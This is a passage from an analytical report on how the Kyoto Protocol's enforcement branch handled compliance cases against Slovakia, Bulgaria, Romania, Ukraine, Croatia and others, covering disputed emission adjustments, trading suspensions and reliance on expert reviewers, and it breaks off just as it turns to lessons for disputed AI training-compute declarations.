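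The IPCC had no default factors for some of the minor road fuels, so the reviewers had used averages from other European countries. For methane from biofuels, the average was 12.71 kilograms per terajoule. Slovakia noted that it would have been 4.9 without Bulgaria, whose factor was 153.73. Even multiplied by 1.21, 4.9 is slightly below Slovakia's own factor of 5.99, so the reviewers would have had no adjustment to make. Slovakia was right that one extreme value had determined the result, but this affected only about 450 tonnes in 2008.

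The choice of countries mattered more for the fluorinated gases. The reviewers' average for foam was 3.64 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per person, and countries ranged from 0.25 in Slovenia to 13.87 in Bulgaria. Slovakia wanted to use only the Czech Republic and Hungary, which averaged 0.44. It argued that Bulgaria was much poorer and used large amounts of foam to store farm produce. It also objected that the reviewers' figures for solvents and for sulphur hexafluoride each came from a single country, and that their figure for perfluorocarbons came from two.

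These were fair criticisms of weak averages, but Slovakia's alternative had similar faults. Slovakia cited training material for reviewers that recommended averaging at least five countries as a rule of thumb, or fewer where few reported a source. Eight countries had reported emissions from foam, but Slovakia proposed using only two. The material also warned against removing a value merely because it was a statistical outlier. Slovakia gave a specific reason for excluding Bulgaria from the foam average, but for Poland and Estonia it said little more than that their values were extreme.

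Slovakia's new figures also showed that the reviewers had been right to question the old ones. By July, Slovakia had raised its estimate of 2008 emissions from foam to 2,019 tonnes, over 140 times what it had reported in October, and its estimate for aerosols and inhalers from zero to 6,591 tonnes. The reviewers' estimates were still much higher, at 23,854 tonnes for foam and 15,546 tonnes for aerosols and inhalers.

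In a footnote, Slovakia pointed out an apparent arithmetical error by the reviewers. They had listed Romania's sulphur hexafluoride emissions from fire extinguishers as 0.14 thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which comes to 0.0065 kilograms per head, but had used 0.16 kilograms per head. The mistake was probably in the unit rather than the calculation. If Romania emitted 0.14 tonnes of the gas itself, which counted as 23,900 times its weight in carbon dioxide, its emissions were 3,346 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 0.16 kilograms per head. Slovakia's correction would then have been wrong because it relied on the incorrect unit in the reviewers' table.

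### What the branch decided about the figures

In UNFCCC's *Decision on preliminary examination* (1 June 2012), the branch decided to consider the disputed figures under the same procedure as the questions about the national system, because the two matters were related and this would preserve Slovakia's procedural rights. Governments did not provide for combining such matters until the following year.

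The branch heard Slovakia in Bonn on 10 and 11 July and took advice from two experts, one of whom had been on the review team. According to UNFCCC's *Decision on a disagreement whether to apply adjustments to inventories* (2012), the experts considered the adjustments insignificant relative to Slovakia's total emissions and thought Slovakia could easily correct the estimates in its next submission. They added that Slovakia could have avoided the adjustments by answering the reviewers' questions adequately.

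At the hearing, Slovakia finally explained the values it had used in the road transport model and why it had chosen them. The experts then advised that the nine road adjustments were no longer necessary. On the fluorinated gases, they said that reviewers could take a country's circumstances into account if it explained them adequately. After hearing this advice, Slovakia accepted all five adjustments.

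On 14 July, well within the 12-week limit, the branch decided by consensus:

- **Road transport.** Slovakia's information was now "sufficiently transparent", so the branch did not apply the adjustments. Slovakia's figures of October 2011 went into the accounts.
- **Fluorinated gases.** Slovakia's acceptance had ended the disagreement, so the branch applied the adjustments as the reviewers had calculated them.

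The ruling removed 88 per cent of the gap for 2008. The remaining adjustments added about 46,000 tonnes a year, or 0.1 per cent of Slovakia's emissions.

The branch treated its task as deciding whether each group of adjustments should apply. Slovakia had asked it to accept the new estimates and modify the adjustments accordingly, but the branch did not choose between the competing figures for foam or aerosols, or propose its own. It also did not discuss whether the reviewers had followed the rules when they chose tier 1 or selected comparison countries.

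For road transport, the branch considered only whether the original reason for the adjustments still applied. The reviewers had made them because they could not follow Slovakia's calculation, and that reason no longer applied once Slovakia had explained it to the experts' satisfaction. The branch did not hold that the reviewers had been wrong to make the adjustments on the information they had. It also did not find that Slovakia's figures were accurate, which is a stronger claim than that they were transparent.

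This standard of review gave the state another chance to explain itself, and it let the branch avoid technical questions that its members, chosen for their legal experience, were poorly qualified to settle. But it worked smoothly because the experts and Slovakia eventually agreed on both groups of figures. The case does not show what the branch would have done if the experts had defended the reviewers' average for foam and Slovakia had still rejected it. Under the rule on disputed adjustments, the branch decides "whether to apply" them, which suggests that it could accept or refuse a reviewer's figure but not substitute a third one.

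Slovakia also had little reason to keep disputing the figures for fluorinated gases. The reviewers had said it could submit revised estimates later, which would replace the adjustments if a future review team accepted them. Slovakia had already included its new figures for foam and aerosols in the inventory it submitted in April 2012.

Of the seven states whose cases are described here, only Slovakia obtained a ruling on disputed adjustments. Greece's adjustments were not part of its case, and Ukraine had accepted its own. It is unclear whether any of the other four states contested an adjustment. The June decision on how to handle Slovakia's dispute cites no precedent.

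### A breach without suspension

The reviewers had also found that Slovakia's national system did not fully perform seven required functions, including data collection, quality control and timely replies to reviewers. The Slovak Hydrometeorological Institute, which managed the inventory, relied on outside specialists and their personal contacts for much of its data. Some of these specialists were unavailable during the visit, which made it harder to answer the reviewers' questions, especially about fluorinated gases. The reviewers did not receive some of the information they needed until the Friday morning, shortly before they were due to present their preliminary findings.

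These weaknesses help explain the dispute over the figures. According to Slovakia's submission, a transport research company compiled the road estimates, and a specialist from the association of refrigeration and air conditioning engineers compiled those for fluorinated gases. The institute's central inventory unit employed two people full-time and one half-time. The permanent staff could not always tell reviewers how a contractor had arrived at a figure.

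At the hearing, the experts also called the adjustments "an indicator of a structural problem" in the national system, especially in how it collected data and emission factors, according to UNFCCC's *Preliminary finding* (2012). Slovakia disagreed, saying that it had dealt with the problems during the review or that they were too small to matter. It also described the measures it had taken since, including new staff and stronger contracts.

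The branch adopted this preliminary finding on the same day as its decision on the adjustments. It considered the dispute over the figures resolved, but found that Slovakia had been in breach of the guidelines for national systems when the reviewers finished their report, because of problems that included the poorly supported estimates. Slovakia could therefore keep its road figures, even though its failure to explain them in time had contributed to a breach.

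The consequences were milder than in the earlier cases. The branch concluded that Slovakia's national system met the requirements but had suffered a "partial operational impairment" during the review. The impairment breached the duty to have a proper system but did not affect Slovakia's eligibility to trade. The branch declared Slovakia non-compliant and required a plan, but did not suspend it.

This distinction is hard to reconcile with the text, because the duty and the eligibility requirement refer to the same guidelines. In a single paragraph, the branch found that Slovakia's system both met those guidelines and fell short of them. It gave no test for when an impairment was only partial. Neither the number of failed functions nor the size of the adjustments explains the difference. Reviewers had identified seven failed functions in Slovakia, six in Ukraine and two in Romania, and Slovakia's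 adjustments were the largest of the three in percentage terms, yet the branch had suspended both Ukraine and Romania.

The severity of the underlying faults is a more plausible explanation. Experts had described severe problems across several sectors in Romania, and Ukraine could not identify the land on which it had planted or cleared forest. Slovakia's reviewers, by contrast, wrote in their summary that its system "generally performs its required functions". The branch may also have wanted a milder response to a less serious fault. A year earlier, it had told Romania that the rules already determined which consequences were proportionate, leaving it no discretion. Its reading of the eligibility requirement in Slovakia's case gave it some of that discretion.

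According to the UNFCCC Compliance Committee, Slovakia told the branch on 18 July 2012 that it would not reply to the preliminary finding, and the branch unanimously confirmed the finding on 17 August. The proceedings had taken 100 days.

The branch had not suspended Slovakia's eligibility, so it had none to restore, but the case stayed open until reviewers could confirm that the system had improved. Slovakia submitted its plan on 20 September, before a review visit from 1 to 6 October. In UNFCCC's *Decision on the review and assessment of the plan* (2012), the branch accepted the plan but said it needed the next review report before it could close the case. In March 2013, Slovakia asked for a finding that it had already corrected the breach, but the branch again chose to wait.

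The report arrived on 6 June 2013, eight months after the visit. It raised no question of implementation and found that Slovakia had enlarged its inventory team and strengthened formal relationships between institutions. Some contracts and earlier recommendations were still outstanding. UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the questions of implementation* (2013) closed the case on 4 July, 321 days after the final decision. Romania had waited exactly as long to regain its eligibility, but Slovakia could trade throughout.

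## What suspension from emissions trading did in practice

Slovakia could keep trading while it repaired its national system, but Greece, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine could not. What the five suspended countries lost depended on whether they had units to sell, whether anyone was buying, and how closely the carbon market their companies used was tied to the Kyoto registries.

### Transfers and project credits

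The international transaction log rejected any transfer of units between a suspended state and another state. UNFCCC's information note on Ukraine says that Ukraine lost none of its credits. A suspended state therefore kept its whole surplus and could sell it after reinstatement, at whatever price it could then get.

A suspended state could still transfer and receive some credits from emission-reducing projects. Under joint implementation, the scheme for projects in Annex I Parties, the host state created credits by converting some of its own units. An eligible state could verify the emission cuts itself (track 1), but a suspended state could transfer credits only from projects whose verification an international committee had supervised (track 2). It could also receive credits forwarded by a developing country that hosted a project. But it had to meet the same eligibility requirements before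 counting those credits towards its target, according to Mondaq's *Three Central and Eastern European Countries Suspended from Kyoto Protocol Carbon Trading*.

Ukrainian project credits stayed on the market during the suspension. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Auctions ERUs* (2012) reported that the pipeline operator Ukrtransgaz would offer 9.8 million of them that February, at a starting price 60 per cent below that of credits from developing countries. The suspension may explain part of the discount. The Moscow Times' *More Ukraine Carbon Trade* (2012) reported that, after reinstatement in March, Ukraine's environmental investment agency announced that the country could again use joint implementation "in full".

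Being able to sell credits from joint implementation projects may have mattered more to Ukraine than the right to sell ordinary units, because companies in the European Union could use project credits to meet their own obligations. *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012), a study of surplus units by the market research firm Point Carbon, reports that the total number of joint implementation credits issued worldwide rose from 128 million at the end of 2011 to 203 million by August 2012, with most of the increase coming from Ukraine and Russia.

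### Companies in the European Union's market

The European Union's emissions trading system capped the emissions of power stations and heavy industry. Each company had to surrender one allowance per tonne emitted and could sell any it did not need. From 2008, each allowance was also a Kyoto unit with an extra element in its identification code, so when a Bulgarian company delivered allowances to a German one, Kyoto units moved from Bulgaria's national registry to Germany's.

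Under the European Union's 2010 registry regulation, a suspended state had to tell its registry administrator not to start any transaction that required eligibility. Transfers within a registry were a separate process, and companies surrendered their allowances to their own government this way. Bulgarian companies could therefore still meet their yearly obligations. Tsolova (2010), in *Bulgaria suspended from U.N. Kyoto carbon trade*, reported for Reuters that they could also still agree deals in the European market but could not move allowances into or out of the national registry, which would hamper trading for immediate delivery.

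The suspension came at a bad time for Bulgarian companies, because the European Commission had approved the country's allowances only two months earlier, in April 2010. Novinite's *Long-Awaited EC Approval Unclogs Bulgaria Carbon Quotas Trade* reports that 132 companies shared 40.3 million allowances for 2009 and had emitted 31.7 Mt, which left 8.6 million allowances to spare. Point Carbon's *Carbon Market Europe* (2010) quoted a price of €15.33 on 10 June, which made the surplus worth about €132 million. The companies kept these allowances but lost access to foreign buyers for seven months, even though the branch had found no fault with their emissions reports.

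Tsolova notes that Greek companies had avoided this problem in 2008 because the European market was not yet linked to the Kyoto system. Greece regained eligibility on 13 November, before the 1 December deadline that the European Union (2008) had set for connecting the registries. The same regulation provided for a looser link, in which allowances moved first and Kyoto units followed in a yearly settlement. In September 2012, Point Carbon described a system in which a central European registry balanced the Kyoto units at intervals instead of moving them with each trade.

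### Who had units to sell

Point Carbon estimated each state's surplus for 2008–2012 from emissions data, forecasts and known trades. For members of the European Union, the total includes an assumed surplus in the companies' trading system. The figures are in millions of units:

| State | Total surplus | Companies' share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 2,593.5 | none | 2,593.5 |
| Romania | 669.0 | 138.4 | 530.6 |
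| Bulgaria | 317.8 | 35.2 | 282.6 |
| Greece | 85.4 | 52.4 | 33.0 |
| Croatia | 5.2 | none | 5.2 |

Governments' own figures were lower. Ukraine expected in June 2010 to have a surplus of more than 1.5 billion units, and Romania was offering at most 300 million for sale.

Greece had much less at stake when the branch suspended it. Its emissions in 2006 were about 26 per cent above 1990 levels, just over its limit of 25 per cent, so it had no obvious surplus to sell and, as Reuters noted, little need to buy. Most of the surplus in the table probably appeared later, when the economic crisis reduced emissions.

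Croatia had expected to buy emissions units, so a long ban on acquiring them could have left it unable to cover its emissions. But it had until after the commitment period ended to buy what it needed, and it regained its eligibility in February 2012. Point Carbon estimated that by then Croatia was heading for a small surplus.

### Prices and missed sales

Governments sold their surplus units in large, privately negotiated deals, so the prices are estimates. The table compares Point Carbon's figures with those in the World Bank's *State and Trends of the Carbon Market 2010*:

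| Period | Point Carbon | *State and Trends of the Carbon Market 2010* | States suspended for all or part of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2008 | €14 | | Greece |
| 2009 | mostly about €10 | €8–10 | Croatia |
| 2010 | €7–10 | €5–7 | Croatia, Bulgaria |
| Late 2011 | €4–6 | | Croatia, Romania, Ukraine |
| Early 2012 | €2–3 | | Croatia, Romania, Ukraine |
| Mid-2012 | under €2 | | Romania |

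The market was also small. By September 2012, all states together had sold 314 million units in 56 deals, slightly less than Bulgaria's surplus alone. Multiplying a state's whole surplus by the market price therefore greatly overestimates its lost revenue.

Bulgaria had hoped to sell at least 40 million units in 2010. Tsolova valued them at more than €400 million, while AFP's *Bulgaria back in Kyoto carbon trading* (2011) reported expected revenue of up to €250 million a year. The lower figure fits the World Bank's prices for 2010, at which 40 million units would have brought in €200–280 million. Bulgaria would also have struggled to find buyers. All states together sold fewer than 57 million units that year, so its planned sales equalled more than 70 per cent of the market.

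Bulgaria did not reach that volume after its reinstatement either. Point Carbon ranks Ukraine third among all sellers, apparently based on 33 million units sold in 2009, so Bulgaria must have sold fewer than that in total by September 2012. The only Bulgarian sale it names is of 6 million units to Austria in 2012, which would have earned at most €18 million at that year's prices.

**Romania** was discussing its first sale with the Japanese companies Sumitomo and Marubeni in June 2010, according to Point Carbon. Energy Daily's *Kyoto team suspends Romania from carbon market* reported that it was still in talks with two Japanese companies when the branch suspended it 14 months later. The environment minister had valued the 300 million units at about €1.8 billion that January, according to Mediafax's *Romania Suspended From Trading Green Certificates*.

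Romania's Court of Auditors later estimated the missed revenue at €3 billion, according to ACTMedia's *Romania lost the opportunity to get 3 billion euro*. Romania Insider's *Romania loses EUR 3 billion from carbon emissions trading* (2015) gives the calculation as 515 million surplus units at an assumed €6 each. The estimate values the whole surplus at a price that soon collapsed, and assumes Romania could have found buyers for far more units than all states combined had sold since 2008.

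Actual sales suggest a much smaller loss. According to Point Carbon, all states together sold about 11 million units in the second half of 2011 and 20 million in 2012 up to September, a period that covers Romania's entire suspension. If Romania had made all of those sales at €6 a unit, it would have earned about €190 million. A lower price might have attracted more buyers, so the loss could have exceeded this, but a loss in the billions is implausible.

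**Ukraine** had trouble selling units well before its suspension. In 2009 it sold 30 million to Japan and 3 million to Spain, but two larger deals, for 50 million and 100 million units, fell through because the buyers had no confirmed authority to make them. In April 2010, Japan asked Ukraine to account for the money it had paid. The World Bank's report suggests that the alleged misuse of these proceeds may have cost Ukraine its place as the leading seller that year. Point Carbon blames Ukraine's poor prospects on political scandals as well as the suspension. (The Moscow Times gives a much higher figure for Ukraine's sales, over 100 million units since 2009, but this does not fit Point Carbon's more detailed account.)

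None of these reports mentions a signed contract that was cancelled because of a suspension. The documented losses came from being shut out of the market for months while prices fell. Buyers wanted sellers to spend the proceeds on emissions cuts or other environmental projects, and every known deal included such a commitment. Bulgaria was counting on the money to reduce its budget deficit and Romania to pay down its national debt, so their forecasts may have been optimistic even without a suspension.

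### Whether the sanction changed behaviour

The expected revenue, realistic or not, drew political attention to work that both governments had neglected. Energia.gr's *Bulgaria Suspended from CO2 Emissions Trading* quotes Bulgaria's environment minister, Nona Karadzhova, calling the UN report "devastating" and blaming "criminal inaction" for the expected loss of accreditation. AFP's *Romanian official quits after carbon market suspension* (2011) reports that the head of Romania's environment agency resigned two days after the country's suspension, saying he was bearing the consequences of his predecessors' errors. The Court of Auditors also blamed the agency.

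Funding decisions in Bulgaria and Romania are the best evidence that the sanction worked. Both countries had left known improvements to their inventories unfunded for years, then found the money after reviewers criticised their systems but before the enforcement branch suspended them. The threat of suspension therefore seems to have had more effect than suspension. Ukraine had also made most of its improvements by the time its suspension began.

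The length of the suspensions is weaker evidence. Greece, which had little to sell, regained eligibility to trade after 210 days, and Bulgaria, which expected to earn hundreds of millions of euros, after 221. Bulgaria should have been faster if lost revenue had determined the pace. But both states spent much of that time waiting for reviewers and the enforcement branch, so the similar durations don't show that money was irrelevant.

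Publicity plausibly explains why Greece, the first state to be suspended, acted quickly despite having few financial reasons to do so. Publicity did not persuade Croatia, which stayed suspended for 804 days, but Croatia had more to lose by giving in. Accepting the reviewers' figures meant giving up 16.6 million units, worth roughly €130–170 million at the World Bank's 2009 prices, while the suspension blocked sales that Croatia had not planned to make.

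Pressure from the European Union may have influenced Croatia, which was negotiating to join. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because Greece, Bulgaria and Romania were already members when their systems failed, and Ukraine, a non-member, had the shortest suspension. The EU's carbon market may still have added to the pressure on Bulgaria by giving more than 130 companies a stake in the outcome.

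Technical help also played a part, since reviewers gave each state a detailed list of faults. But several states had received similar recommendations for years without acting on them, so the advice is a better explanation of how they fixed the faults than of why their governments finally paid for the work.

Slovakia improved its system without being suspended, but its faults were milder, and it had faced possible suspension until the branch's preliminary finding. The cases therefore suggest only that the threat of losing market access helped release money for repairs in states that hoped to sell units. Other pressures could produce similar results.

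### When the market lost its value

A trading ban has little force against a state that does not want to trade. Russia had the largest surplus, an estimated 5.9 billion units, but Point Carbon thought domestic politics made Russia unlikely to sell any during the commitment period. Russia would have lost little from suspension beyond some of its project credits. Canada would have been about 500 million units short if it had stayed in the Protocol. It withdrew instead of making up the difference, so a ban on buying would not have put much pressure on it either.

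Falling prices made a suspension more costly for a state that had been about to sell, because its units were worth less by the time it could trade again. Romania's environment minister announced in July 2012 that the country was ready to resume trading "immediately", according to *Romania to resume trading carbon emission rights* (2012), but the price had dropped from about €6 to under €2 during the suspension. But lower prices also reduced what the next state stood to lose from a suspension. Some sellers were already refusing deals because the price was too low to pay for credible environmental projects.

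Governments reduced the value of old units further in Doha at the end of 2012. *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss, 2013) explains that states could carry their surplus into the second commitment period, but only states with a new target could sell it, and only to each other. Each buyer could acquire old units equal to at most 2 per cent of its first-period assigned amount. Australia, Japan, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Norway and Switzerland declared they would not buy any, and the European Union said its existing climate legislation did not allow their use for compliance.

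## How the branch handled evidence across the cases

The enforcement branch decided cases at much the same pace throughout, even as falling unit prices changed what a suspension cost. In the cases below where it found a breach, it took between 91 and 132 days from receiving the question, whether the dispute was about Greek staffing or the wording of the Protocol. The length of the suspensions varied far more, from 149 to 804 days.

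| State and year of receipt | What was in dispute | Days from receipt to decision | Days suspended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece (2007) | Continuity of inventory staff | 108 | 210 | Reinstated after a new visit |
| Canada (2008) | Missing registry | 62 | 0 | Branch did not proceed further |
| Croatia (2009) | 3.5 Mt added to the base year | 91 | 804 | Reinstated after accepting the reviewers' figures |
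| Bulgaria (2010) | Staff and institutions | 110 | 221 | Reinstated after a new visit |
| Romania (2011) | Methods and data, especially on land use | 107 | 321 | Reinstated after a new visit |
| Ukraine (2011) | Missing data, especially on land use | 128 | 149 | Reinstated after a new visit |
| Slovakia (2012), figures | 14 adjustments | 66 | 0 | Branch applied five and refused nine |
| Slovakia (2012), system | Data collection and quality control | 100 | 0 | Breach and plan, no suspension |
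| Kazakhstan (2019) | National system, registry, land-use data, one group of adjustments | 127 | Had not yet qualified | Breach and plan; branch applied the adjustments |
| Kazakhstan (2020) | Largely the same faults | 132 | Had not yet qualified | Second finding of breach |

The branch took a similar time to decide each case because the expedited procedure set the timetable, and the branch had no means of investigating a difficult case for longer. The length of a suspension depended on when reviewers could visit, when the branch next met and, for Croatia, when the state conceded.

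### The shorter cases

Lithuania's case came from the same round of reviews as Romania's and Ukraine's. According to the UNFCCC, the Compliance Committee received the case on 8 September 2011, nearly 17 months after the inventory under review was due. Reviewers had questioned Lithuania's national system and the yearly information it submitted with its inventory. The branch found Lithuania in breach and required it to produce a plan.

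The Kazakhstan case raised the new question of whether a state had to keep accounts for a target that did not yet bind it. Kazakhstan had not ratified the Doha Amendment, which gave it a target for 2013 to 2020, but it had submitted the report that reviewers use to check a state's assigned amount. According to UNFCCC's *Preliminary finding on questions of implementation with respect to Kazakhstan* (2019), the government said it did not intend to ratify in the next few years and had therefore built a registry only for domestic trading. The branch accepted that each state decides whether to ratify an amendment. But it held that the reporting and review duties in Articles 7 and 8 of the Protocol applied anyway, and that Kazakhstan would need proper accounts if the amendment took effect for it late in the period.

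The ruling changed little at first. Suspension put little pressure on Kazakhstan's government, which had no plans to trade abroad. UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol compliance procedure with respect to Kazakhstan* shows that Kazakhstan submitted its plan more than three months late and had to revise it. The branch accepted the revised plan, with recommendations, on 28 July 2020. Five weeks later, the committee received another review report, which found that Kazakhstan still had no registry and had again left out the required information on forests and other land. The branch found a second breach in January 2021, and in 2023 it was considering Kazakhstan's fifth progress report, according to UNFCCC.

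The facilitative branch contacted Monaco in 2010 about a late national communication, the periodic report in which a state describes its climate policies. A decade later, the enforcement branch considered questions about Monaco's compliance in the year to September 2021, UNFCCC reports. The last case concerned Liechtenstein. UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein* (2025) closed it on 23 September 2025, 231 days after the final decision. The enforcement branch had no other open questions and saw no need to schedule further meetings, according to UNFCCC.

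### Four kinds of dispute

These cases involved disputes over a state's capacity to keep accounts, a missing instrument, the meaning of a counting rule, and the accuracy of an estimate. The branch relied on reviewers to a different extent in each kind of dispute.

Reviewers had the most influence over questions of capacity. For Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Slovakia, the branch accepted each team's conclusion that the national system was deficient when the team finished its report. It lifted the four suspensions only after another team had visited and reported favourably, so reviewers largely determined when a suspension began and when it could end. The branch had good reason to rely on them, because they had interviewed staff and gone through the archives, which its members could not do from Bonn. It questioned the reviewers closely before reinstating Bulgaria and Ukraine, but accepted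 their answers. It was more independent in deciding consequences, and declined to suspend Slovakia.

Cases about a missing registry left less room for judgement, because a test could show whether a registry worked. In Canada's case, the review report's conclusion was right in April but out of date by June, so the branch relied instead on a test report that was two days old. Kazakhstan had no suitable registry to test. Neither government disputed the reviewers' findings, so the branch only had to decide whether the situation had changed since.

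The branch did not have to defer to the reviewers on what a counting rule meant, and Croatia's reviewers had said their assessment was purely technical. The branch interpreted the Protocol itself and reached the same result as the reviewers. It did the same when it decided which duties bound Kazakhstan before ratification. In both cases it consulted technical experts but no outside lawyers. Legal advice might have helped with Croatia's arguments, several of which the branch answered only briefly.

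Two disputes over estimates ended in opposite rulings. The branch refused to apply nine adjustments to Slovakia's road transport emissions after the experts withdrew their support for them. Kazakhstan had disagreed with adjustments to its coking coal emissions for 2013 to 2015. The branch gave it an extra chance to respond by issuing a preliminary decision, which the rules on adjustments do not require. Kazakhstan sent no comments, and the branch applied the reviewers' figures.

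In these cases, the branch never put its own technical judgement above that of all its experts. When it departed from a review report on a technical point, as with Canada's registry and Slovakia's road emissions, the experts had already advised that new information changed the assessment. The branch deferred to the latest expert advice, so a state that wanted to overturn a finding had to persuade the experts. The surest way was to give them the missing information in a form they could check.

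When the experts disagreed, as they did over Greece, the branch could side with the more cautious one.

### Reviewers as advisers on their own reports

The branch relied on experts, so their independence mattered, yet many of them were advising on reports they had helped to write. In the seven main cases and Kazakhstan's first case, the branch invited 26 experts to advise before it ruled, and 14 of them had served on the team that wrote the review report in that case. The share ranged from a third of the experts for Bulgaria to all three for Croatia.

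People tend to defend their own conclusions, so experts who served on a review team may not be impartial when they advise the branch about that review. This concern is strongest when a state disputes the review itself, as Greece and Romania did, because the experts are then judging a complaint about their own team's work. The branch usually summarised the experts' advice jointly, which made any bias harder to assess.

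The branch had practical reasons for inviting reviewers. Nobody prosecuted cases before it. The secretariat did not argue for a breach, and the review team was not a party, so someone had to explain the report and answer the state's objections. Only the reviewers had seen the records and met the staff. The branch also invited at least one expert from outside the team in every case except Croatia's, where the lack of one did limited harm because the dispute was about law.

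Reviewers changed their advice on Canada's registry and Slovakia's road emissions, which offers some reassurance about bias. But in both cases the state had supplied new information, so the reviewers could change their advice without admitting a mistake. The cases do not show how readily a reviewer would have conceded that the original report was wrong.

The branch could have heard reviewers as witnesses to what they had found, and asked only outsiders to advise on whether the findings were sound. This clearer division of roles would have met most of the objection with little extra effort.

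### Whether different teams applied the same standard

Reviewers also decided which states came before the branch, because no state ever successfully brought a case against another. They rarely used this power. By the committee's figures, they raised questions in three of the 38 initial reviews they completed, about Greece, Canada and Croatia. They raised questions in another three of the 38 reviews of submissions made in 2010.

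In a chapter on the Compliance Committee, the legal scholar Zahar notes that review teams had broad discretion in deciding what to report. *The Desirability of Depoliticization* (Huggins, 2015) cites Zahar's further point that loose drafting left it unclear which requirements were mandatory. Two careful teams could therefore treat the same fault differently, and so could successive reviews of one country, as Bulgaria's history suggests.

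The gap was wider for other reports, such as national communications. In October 2009, Luxembourg's was nearly four years overdue, but the Compliance Committee could only note this "with increasing concern" and ask governments what action it was allowed to take, according to UNFCCC records.

Six of the first eight states to come before the enforcement branch were former communist countries. Weaker institutions and tighter budgets could explain this, and the review reports describe plenty of both. Reviewers may also have referred these states more readily than richer ones with similar faults. Testing this possibility would require comparing the faults in all the review reports, including the many that led to no case, because the case documents cover only the states that reviewers referred.

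The committee took the concern seriously. In 2009, it noted that the secretariat had made progress in finding more experts and was organising activities to make reviews more consistent. By 2011, members of the branch had access to the reviewers' training courses, and its chairperson and vice-chairperson had arrangements to attend the yearly meetings of lead reviewers.

Those meetings helped with consistency but created a transparency problem. The March 2011 meeting was closed, and the committee heard the vice-chairperson's account of it in closed session, so states could not know what the people who judged cases and the people who referred them had said to each other. The committee had meanwhile agreed, according to UNFCCC, that members must not discuss a pending case with representatives of the state concerned and must report any approach, but this rule did not mention reviewers.

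The complaint about consistency was a weak defence, because a state's deficient system is still deficient even if reviewers overlooked the same faults elsewhere. But no body could decide whether a particular state had been treated unequally. The branch told both Croatia and Romania that it had no mandate to examine how reviewers had done their work, and the full committee could discuss consistency only in general terms.

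### Appeal to a political conference

An appeal court might have filled that gap, but under the Protocol appeals went only to the meeting of the Parties. Appeals were also restricted to emission targets and due process, which on its face excluded most of the cases. Croatia filed the only appeal, and it ended without a ruling.

For most states, the only reconsideration came from the branch itself, between the preliminary finding and the final decision. Greece, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine all contested their preliminary findings at this stage, and the branch confirmed its conclusion every time. Members may have been willing to change their minds, but no new review could finish in time to show that a state had fixed its problems. Still, the outcomes support Bulgaria's complaint that the second stage could hardly change the result.

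The arrangement had some advantages. Requiring a three-quarters majority to override a decision made it hard for a state to escape through diplomacy, and limiting appeals to due process kept governments from rehearing technical evidence they were badly placed to judge. But a court is the best body to handle due process claims. A small independent panel could have ruled on Croatia's two procedural complaints in weeks without touching the technical findings. Huggins quotes the legal scholar Geir Ulfstein, who argues that an independent body given real power must be bound by procedural safeguards. The branch had strong safeguards up to the point of decision, but those that applied afterwards were weak.

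Members' independence also depended on who paid their travel costs. They served as individuals, but the treaty's budget paid only for those from eligible developing countries and former communist states. The committee repeatedly asked governments to fund travel for all members, to protect their independence and to ensure enough of them could attend at short notice. In 2009, the UNFCCC recorded with regret that the proposed budget kept the existing practice. The committee was still asking in 2011, the year the branch delayed Ukraine's hearing for lack of a quorum.

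### What scholars and former members concluded

The most favourable assessment comes from two people who had sat on the branch: Oberthür, its chair from 2008, and Lefeber, the lone dissenter in Greece's case. *Das System der Erfüllungskontrolle des Kyoto-Protokolls* (Oberthür and Lefeber, 2012) calls the compliance system a landmark in environmental governance and argues that its first eight cases proved the enforcement branch could resolve breaches effectively within the rules. Both men knew the proceedings first-hand, but they were also assessing their own work.

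The main weakness they identify is in the facilitative branch, which was supposed to advise states before their problems became breaches. It had hardly been used. In an early test in 2006, South Africa complained to it, on behalf of a bloc of developing countries, that 15 states were late with their progress reports.

The branch dropped the complaints against Latvia and Slovenia, which had submitted their reports by then. It made no decision on the other 13, because its members could not agree on whether a letter on behalf of a group counted as a submission by a state.

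Huggins is more critical, and sees the facilitative branch's inactivity as a problem for the enforcement cases too. In its place, expert review teams did much of the work of persuading states to comply. Huggins describes their methods as ad hoc and partly diplomatic, and questions whether small teams of technical experts could apply them reliably and consistently. She proposes limiting reviewers to technical and procedural tasks and leaving facilitation to the facilitative branch, with safeguards for due process.

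The disagreement affects how much trust the review reports deserve. Oberthür and Lefeber treat the enforcement branch as a success and its partner branch as underused. If Huggins is right, the same people were helping states fix their accounts, deciding when to stop helping and refer them, and then advising the branch on the result. Bulgaria's case fits her description, since years of recommendations came before any referral. But informal help also let reviewers persuade Croatia and Romania to correct large errors without a ruling, and strictly separating the roles might have sent more of those errors to a slower formal procedure.

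Zahar is more reserved than either, noting that most of the cases involved faults of institutional design that states soon repaired. This may show that the branch succeeded, or that it spent its time on the easier problems. In a master's thesis, *Enforcement under the Global Climate Regime*, Zena (2013) credits the Protocol with making enforcement an important function of an environmental treaty, but objects that it had no means of enforcing its most important decisions.

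### Canada's withdrawal

Canada is the clearest example of that limit. The government had already called its emission target unachievable when the branch closed the registry case, but the branch could not rule on whether a country had met its target until the true-up period ended.

The facilitative branch could have acted earlier, since one of its tasks was to give early warning of a likely breach. According to the UNFCCC, the branch noted in October 2011 that the latest review of Canada's inventory pointed to potential problems in meeting the country's commitments, and agreed to return to the issue at future meetings. Two months later, Canada gave notice of withdrawal from the Protocol. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, just before the commitment period ended, so Canada never had to submit final accounts.

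The penalty for missing a target gave Canada little reason to stay in the Protocol. Point Carbon estimated that Canada would fall short by about 500 million units. At 1.3 units for each missing unit, the penalty would have taken about 650 million from Canada's next assigned amount. But a state had a next assigned amount only if it accepted another target, and Canada did not. Huggins reports that the system's failure to deal with Canada drew heavy criticism.

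Nobody disputed that Canada's emissions were far above the target, so better evidence would not have helped. The accounts made the breach foreseeable years in advance, but the branch had no power to act on a forecast, and a state could withdraw from the Protocol before the branch could find it in breach.

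## What the cases suggest for disputed compute declarations

No international body judges declarations of training compute, so any lessons for such a body from the Kyoto cases are inferences from a different field. But some governments already use training compute to decide which AI models need closer oversight, and researchers have drafted treaties that would limit such compute. Either kind of rule could lead to disputes similar to those the enforcement branch heard.

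### Compute thresholds already in law

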